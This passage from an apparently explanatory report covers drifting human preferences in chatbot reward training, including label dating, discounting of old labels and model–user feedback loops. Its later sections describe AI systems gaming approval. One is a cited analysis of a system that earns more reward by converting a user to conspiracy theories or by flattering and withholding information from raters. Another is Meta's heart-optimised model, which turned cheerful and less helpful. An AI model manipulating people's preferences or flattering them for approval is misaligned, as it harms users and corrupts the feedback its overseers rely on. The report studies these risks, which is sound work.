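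This growth in error as labels age is small compared with the effect of inconsistent choices. When the researchers trained on a random 80% of each person's choices from all sessions and tested on the rest, the error was 16 points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. Going from the 10th to the 160th choice after training, which is four doublings, would add only about 3 points.

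The study shows that people's choices can change even when nothing obvious has happened in between, perhaps because participants were tiring or forming clearer views. Paid raters who are new to judging chatbot answers could change in the same way. But the study covered only days, did not involve exposure to AI, and used questions about patients' lives, so it can't show how fast preferences between chatbot answers change over years.

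Developers also usually train one reward model on many people's choices, so if some raters come to care more about a detail and others less, the changes partly cancel out. Voters on Arena shared the rise in rejections, so it did not cancel out. Keswani and colleagues trained one model, a version of GPT-2, on half of everyone's choices, but they had too little data from each session to test whether it got worse over time.

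### A separate threshold for each period

The easiest remedy is to record when people gave each label and which guidelines they followed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* describes a typical dataset entry with no date, although Chen and colleagues write that labels of acceptability "carry a time stamp".

A date helps only if the training method uses it properly. For accept-or-reject labels, a developer can give each period its own intercept, a number that stands for how strict people were at the time:

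log-odds of acceptance = value of the answer − threshold in that period

In the example of the old and new models' answers, the threshold would be 0.98 higher in 2025 than in 2023, and the newer answer would correctly get the higher value. The developer could then set the threshold to either year's level, depending on whether it wants to measure progress or satisfy current users. Choices between two answers don't need the correction, because the threshold cancels out.

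A similar correction worked for film ratings. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million dated ratings by Netflix customers. In early 2004 the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren suggests that Netflix may have started recommending more suitable films, or that people had begun to rate films higher in general, perhaps because the labels on the stars had changed.

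Koren's simple model of Netflix ratings used only each film's popularity and how generously each customer rated, and its typical error was 0.980 stars. Letting both change over time cut the error to 0.961, mostly because of changes in the customers. Letting the spread of each customer's ratings change too cut it to 0.956. Netflix's own recommendation system did only slightly better, at 0.951, although Koren's model ignored what kinds of films each person liked.

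This experiment used real changes in real ratings, unlike the experiments on discounting below. It also had a lot of overlap, because people rated the same films in different years. For chatbots, having people rate saved answers again in each period would provide that overlap, but it would mean paying for some labels twice. A separate threshold also doesn't correct for a change in taste. Correcting for that would require a separate w for every feature in each period, and far more labels to estimate them.

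### Giving old labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed a way to handle changed preferences between answers. They adapted direct preference optimization, a common method that trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Their version multiplies each pair's contribution to training by

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the current time step, t is the step at which someone gave the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, which they used in several experiments, a label from the latest step counts fully. One from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much, and one from 99 steps earlier counts for 0.6%. If γ is 1, every label counts equally and the method becomes the ordinary one.

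They tested it on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they randomly assigned prompts and answers from UltraFeedback to 100 time steps. One reward model chose the better answers before a certain step, and a different one chose them after it. The aim was to predict the second reward model's choices. When the two reward models disagreed about nearly every pair and the switch came late, discounting beat the ordinary method by up to 20 percentage points. When they disagreed about 70% of the pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

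Discounting also helped when the change was gradual. It raised accuracy by more than 10 points when the labels moved between rewarding helpfulness and rewarding safety. In another test, Son and colleagues started with Americans' survey answers and gradually blended in those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting scored above 60% and the ordinary methods about 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference.

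All of this drift was simulated, and much of it was far larger than anything researchers have measured in chatbot users. If one answer in every pair is one unit longer, and the differences in quality are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raising w for length from 0.2 to 0.3 flips only about 4% of the choices. Arena's published weight for length has hardly changed. The experiments show that discounting can make a dataset useful again after a drastic change in preferences, but they give little reason to expect it to help with the small changes that seem more likely.

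The precision lost by giving older labels less weight is easier to estimate. With 100 equal batches of labels and γ at 0.95, each batch gets 95% of the weight of the next newer one, and the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of 39 batches. If preferences haven't changed, the developer loses about 60% of the information for no benefit. Son and colleagues found no loss in a test without drift, but that test used thousands of pairs judged by one consistent reward model, and human labels are noisier.

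Their mathematical guarantee also shows how drift makes learning harder. The error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods when preferences are stable. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times. The guarantee also assumes that γ is set according to the total amount of drift, which a developer would rarely know.

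*PEARL* (2026) describes a more selective method for cases where only some users have changed. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users gradually reversed over three rounds of training, then stopped changing. After ten rounds, the method earned 3.6 points more reward than one that always acted on its current best estimate. The paper's tests exclude indefinite drift as unrealistic. Rejections on Arena were still rising after more than a year, so a developer might have to wait a long time for standards to settle.

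### When old labels are worth keeping

Koren tried discounting old ratings in the Netflix data at many rates. Predictions improved as the discount got smaller and were best with no discount, even though customers' tastes and rating habits had changed. Old ratings still helped show which films appealed to the same people, and each person had rated too few films for the model to do without the older ratings.

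The same trade-off applies to choices between answers. Suppose 60% of people preferred answer A to answer B when a developer collected 400 labels, and 62% prefer it now. The developer has 100 new labels. Using only those gives a typical error of 4.9 percentage points. Using all 500 pulls the estimate 1.6 points towards the old figure, but reduces random error enough to bring the typical total error down to 2.7 points. If 70% now preferred A, including the old labels would instead raise the typical error from 4.6 points to 8.3. In this example, the old labels are worth keeping unless preferences have moved by more than about 5 points.

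Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite in *Time and the Value of Data*. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on Reddit posts from different periods and tested how well each predicted the next word in recent posts. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text. They also proved that even unlimited old data can be less useful than a limited amount of new data, and that adding old data can make a model less accurate. But they were studying word use, which changes all the time as new names and slang appear. Preferences between answers may change much more slowly.

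Collecting new labels updates the prompts, answers and judges all at once. At Meta, adding the December batch raised the reward model's accuracy on December's choices from 61.9% to 74.2%. This is the most expensive option, and because all three change together, it's impossible to tell which had gone out of date. Developers can still keep the old labels, since Meta's last reward model did well on every batch after training on all of them.

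A developer could start by collecting a small set of new labels and using them only to test models trained on the old labels. Several people should judge each pair, because a single rater's labels can hide an improvement. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs that three raters had agreed about. Its accuracy against a single rater's labels was 59.0% before and after training, but on pairs where all three raters agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

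Valavi and colleagues' method for measuring the value of old text would also work for preference data. If a reward model trained on 10,000 old pairs predicts today's choices as well as one trained on 6,000 new pairs, each old pair is worth 0.6 of a new one. The test should use about as much data as the developer plans to train on, because Valavi and colleagues show that larger datasets lose a greater share of their value as they age.

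## Can training on drifting ratings push tastes further?

In theory, training on drifting ratings can push tastes further. A model's style may shape what users like, their ratings then shape the next model, and that model shapes users' tastes in turn. There is good evidence that ratings change models, but much weaker evidence that models change users' tastes. No study has followed this whole cycle in a deployed assistant.

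### The loop in two equations

As an illustration, let style be the amount of some feature in a model's answers, such as warmth or formatting. Developers train each model on ratings, so its style follows the taste weight w. Users then get used to the style, and their taste follows it:

style = k × w

next w = 0.2 + h × style

Here k is how strongly training responds to taste, h is how strongly exposure changes taste, and 0.2 is the weight people would have without exposure. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured k or h for a chatbot. The table shows w when k is 2.

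| Round | h = 0.25 | h = 0.6 | h = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Long run | 0.40 | Keeps growing | 0.13 |

The result depends on k × h, which is how much next round's w changes for each unit change in w now. In the first column the product is 0.5, so each change is half the size of the last and w settles at 0.4. That is double the starting weight, so a loop can strengthen a taste a great deal even if w eventually stops growing. In the second column the product is 1.2 and w keeps growing. A developer could stop this growth by making training respond less to taste. Lowering k from 2 to 1 cuts the product to 0.6, and w settles at 0.5.

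In the last column, habituation lowers people's taste for the style, so the next model has less of it and w settles below its starting point. People may also acquire a taste and later tire of it. If h is 0.6 but we subtract 0.3 × style² from the next w, it rises from 0.2 to 0.39, then to 0.49, and levels off at 0.5.

A style can also take over a model's output when users' tastes hardly change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, simulated users who picked their favourites from a model's pictures, then trained the next model only on those favourites. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, cat pictures took over instead.

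The users' taste favoured one kind of picture from the start and moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so repeated selection caused most of the shift in that output. When 90% of each round's training data came from a fixed, balanced set of real pictures, the shares of each kind of picture stayed nearly even, whichever taste the users started with.

Wei and colleagues also proved that enough outside data always leads to a single stable outcome, but the proof assumes the worst case. At the settings they used, it guarantees this only if the model's own pictures make up no more than about one in ten billion training examples, although the simulation was stable at one in ten.

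### When changing the person pays

In the two equations, taste changes as a side effect of training. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can earn more reward by changing what a person wants.

Their starting point is the standard mathematical model of a system that takes one action after another and tries to maximise its total reward. Normally a single reward function R scores every action. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function:

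total reward = sum over all steps of R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

This total has no definite value until somebody decides which θ should score each step.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is higher than the total for leaving him alone. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

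A chatbot's users have a taste weight w and an acceptance threshold r, both of which would be part of θ. A system that maximises approval could increase it by writing better answers, but also by making users less demanding or fonder of a style it can easily produce.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people who can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the system plans far enough ahead and can earn a higher average reward after the switch, its best strategy is to cause the switch. They compare eight possible objectives and find a serious drawback in each. The table shows four of these objectives.

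| Preferences that score each step | Argument for using them | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Changing someone's mind earns nothing directly | People may stay tied to wishes they have outgrown |
| Current at that step | That is the person having the experience | An early loss can pay for a person who is easier to please |
| Final | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
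| All, each compared with doing nothing | No version of the person ends up worse off | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Using initial preferences is not always safe. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, the system will keep showing them to him and will convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Collecting his preferences again may not help, because once converted he will ask for more of the same. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

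Judging a system by users' final preferences gives it even more freedom to change them, because Bob, once converted, approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human ratings resembles this case, since raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. A model can then earn high ratings by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives, because the system can't benefit from slow changes in someone's taste. But it can create others. Clickbait gets a click now and loses trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to show it. A chatbot trained with rewards for single answers has little incentive to change users' tastes over months. It would have more if it were rewarded when users were still active weeks later.

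### Shifting raters' standards on purpose

Developers can also change how people rate. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the assumptions of the training method. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then saw pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair.

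You can sensibly choose between paths by counting the points collected along each one or by judging how close the driver's decisions were to the best possible ones. These methods can disagree when a path collects a coin while heading away from the goal, because the coin adds points even if the driver should have gone the other way.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other:

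- They showed about 40 people in each group how the paths scored under one rule, without telling them to use it. Choices moved significantly towards whichever rule they showed.
- They taught ten people in each group to apply one of the rules, which also worked for both. When people moved to a different game, only the points rule carried over, perhaps because the other was tiring to calculate.
- They changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards the points rule. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

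Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule moved people significantly towards the decision rule instead.

This is good evidence that researchers can deliberately shift people's rating standards, at least for a short time. It does not show that people came to value different things, because the researchers told them what everything in the game was worth and wanted to change only how they used that information. The tasks were also very different from judging chatbot answers, where people bring their own tastes.

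The same methods could keep a standard steady. Chen and colleagues cite research in which defining each level of a rating scale helped counter drift. A developer could also tell raters not to reward flattery, but users who give a thumbs up or thumbs down wouldn't see that instruction.

Some raters may resist this feedback loop without being asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment because they knew an AI would learn from their answers. A user who enjoys flattery but thinks it is bad for people might therefore vote against it.

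### Which links have researchers observed?

The link from ratings to the next model is the best supported. Meta trained versions of a Llama 3 model with different amounts of extra reward for answers likely to get a heart from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a live test that randomly assigned users to these versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the largest extra reward got 28% more hearts than the version with no extra reward, or about 1.28 per 1,000 answers instead of 1.

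The model's tone became more cheerful, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and training picked up this habit even though it had little to do with good answers.

Meta did not test whether using the cheerful version changed what people gave hearts to. One reward model's predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual changes in hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. Users' taste for the things that earn hearts therefore probably didn't change drastically between those tests, but a slow change could have gone unnoticed.

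A model's effect on its users' tastes is much less certain, and even its direction is unclear. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes both the mere exposure effect, which would make h positive, and adaptation, which could make it negative. In research the paper cites, each additional exposure raised liking by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar a product was.

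Evidence from language use is suggestive but indirect. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words typical of AI models have spread into spontaneous speech, but it did not measure ratings. In the four-week trial of warm and cold models, warmth became less appealing even as people grew sadder about stopping.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came closest to reproducing a full loop in the laboratory. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and said whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

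New participants then judged more groups of faces, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers were "sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. When the researchers replaced the network with people who had learned from other people's answers, the bias did not grow in this way.

The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Training on accurate labels with a 3% bias produced a network with a 3% bias, but training on random labels with the same bias produced one that classified every group as sad. Chatbot ratings are noisy too, so a reward model could exaggerate a slight preference. But chatbot users don't normally see a reward model's score after each rating they give. The experiment also didn't train another network on the judgments of people the first one had influenced.

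For chatbots, too, no study has shown both that using a deployed model changed people's ratings and that training on those ratings pushed the next model further in the same direction. The harsher verdicts on Arena don't show this either, because a higher acceptance threshold r doesn't make training favour one style over another. The loop requires a change in the taste weight w, for which there is limited evidence.

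### The search for a full cycle

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for signs of a loop in real use. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave free access to ChatGPT's models for a year, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. Their main analysis covered ideas related to morality, politics or religion.

If newer models learn from users and pass popular ideas back to them, variety among users' messages should start falling faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes that could be studied. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

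Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for each person's usual level of variety. New versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

Even a clear result would not have shown that training on drifting ratings pushes tastes further. The study measured what people wrote about, which can narrow without any change in how they judge answers. It also assumed that the new versions had learned from people like these users, and did not trace any change in the users' ratings into a later model.

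To test the loop directly, researchers could give two groups the same assistant and retrain each group's copy every month. The first group's copy would learn from that group's ratings, and the second group's copy from the ratings of new people who had never used it. Both groups would judge the same saved pairs of answers throughout. If the loop matters, the first group's taste weight and its assistant's style should move further than the second's.

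### Whose standard should a developer follow?

If a model helped create a preference, training it on ratings that reflect that preference could strengthen the preference further. Two papers nevertheless offer reasons for developers to follow users' present standards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* argues that paid raters follow rules written by researchers, which may not reflect what ordinary users want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems tied to old preferences will fit people less well as values change, and may slow that change.

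Keeping a fixed standard weakens the loop, as the fixed set of pictures did in Wei and colleagues' simulation. It also protects users from a model that gets higher ratings by making them easier to please. But a fixed standard can preserve mistakes as well as good judgments. For example, people may have learned to ask for sources because earlier models made them up, and a developer who kept the old standard would ignore that lesson.

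A third option is to give more weight to judgments people make after longer use. Kirk and colleagues argue that the brief ratings used in training overestimate how much people will like a warm model in the long run. They found a similar pattern for topics. Emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than political ones in the first session, but over the full month the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

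Later judgments have problems too, because the model has already influenced the people who give them. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to final preferences. It also matters which later signal a developer uses. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people may come back because they are attached to a chatbot, even if they enjoy it less than they used to.

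*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers cannot avoid deciding which changes in preference count as improvements. To find out where that decision matters, a developer could have the same people judge saved pairs of answers before they start using an assistant and again some months later. If their choices stay the same, the developer would choose the same answer under the present, fixed and later standards. If their choices shift toward answers with sources, most developers would probably want to follow them. But if people have come to prefer answers that praise them, the developer has to decide whether to supply more praise, and a higher approval rate is not enough to justify doing so.
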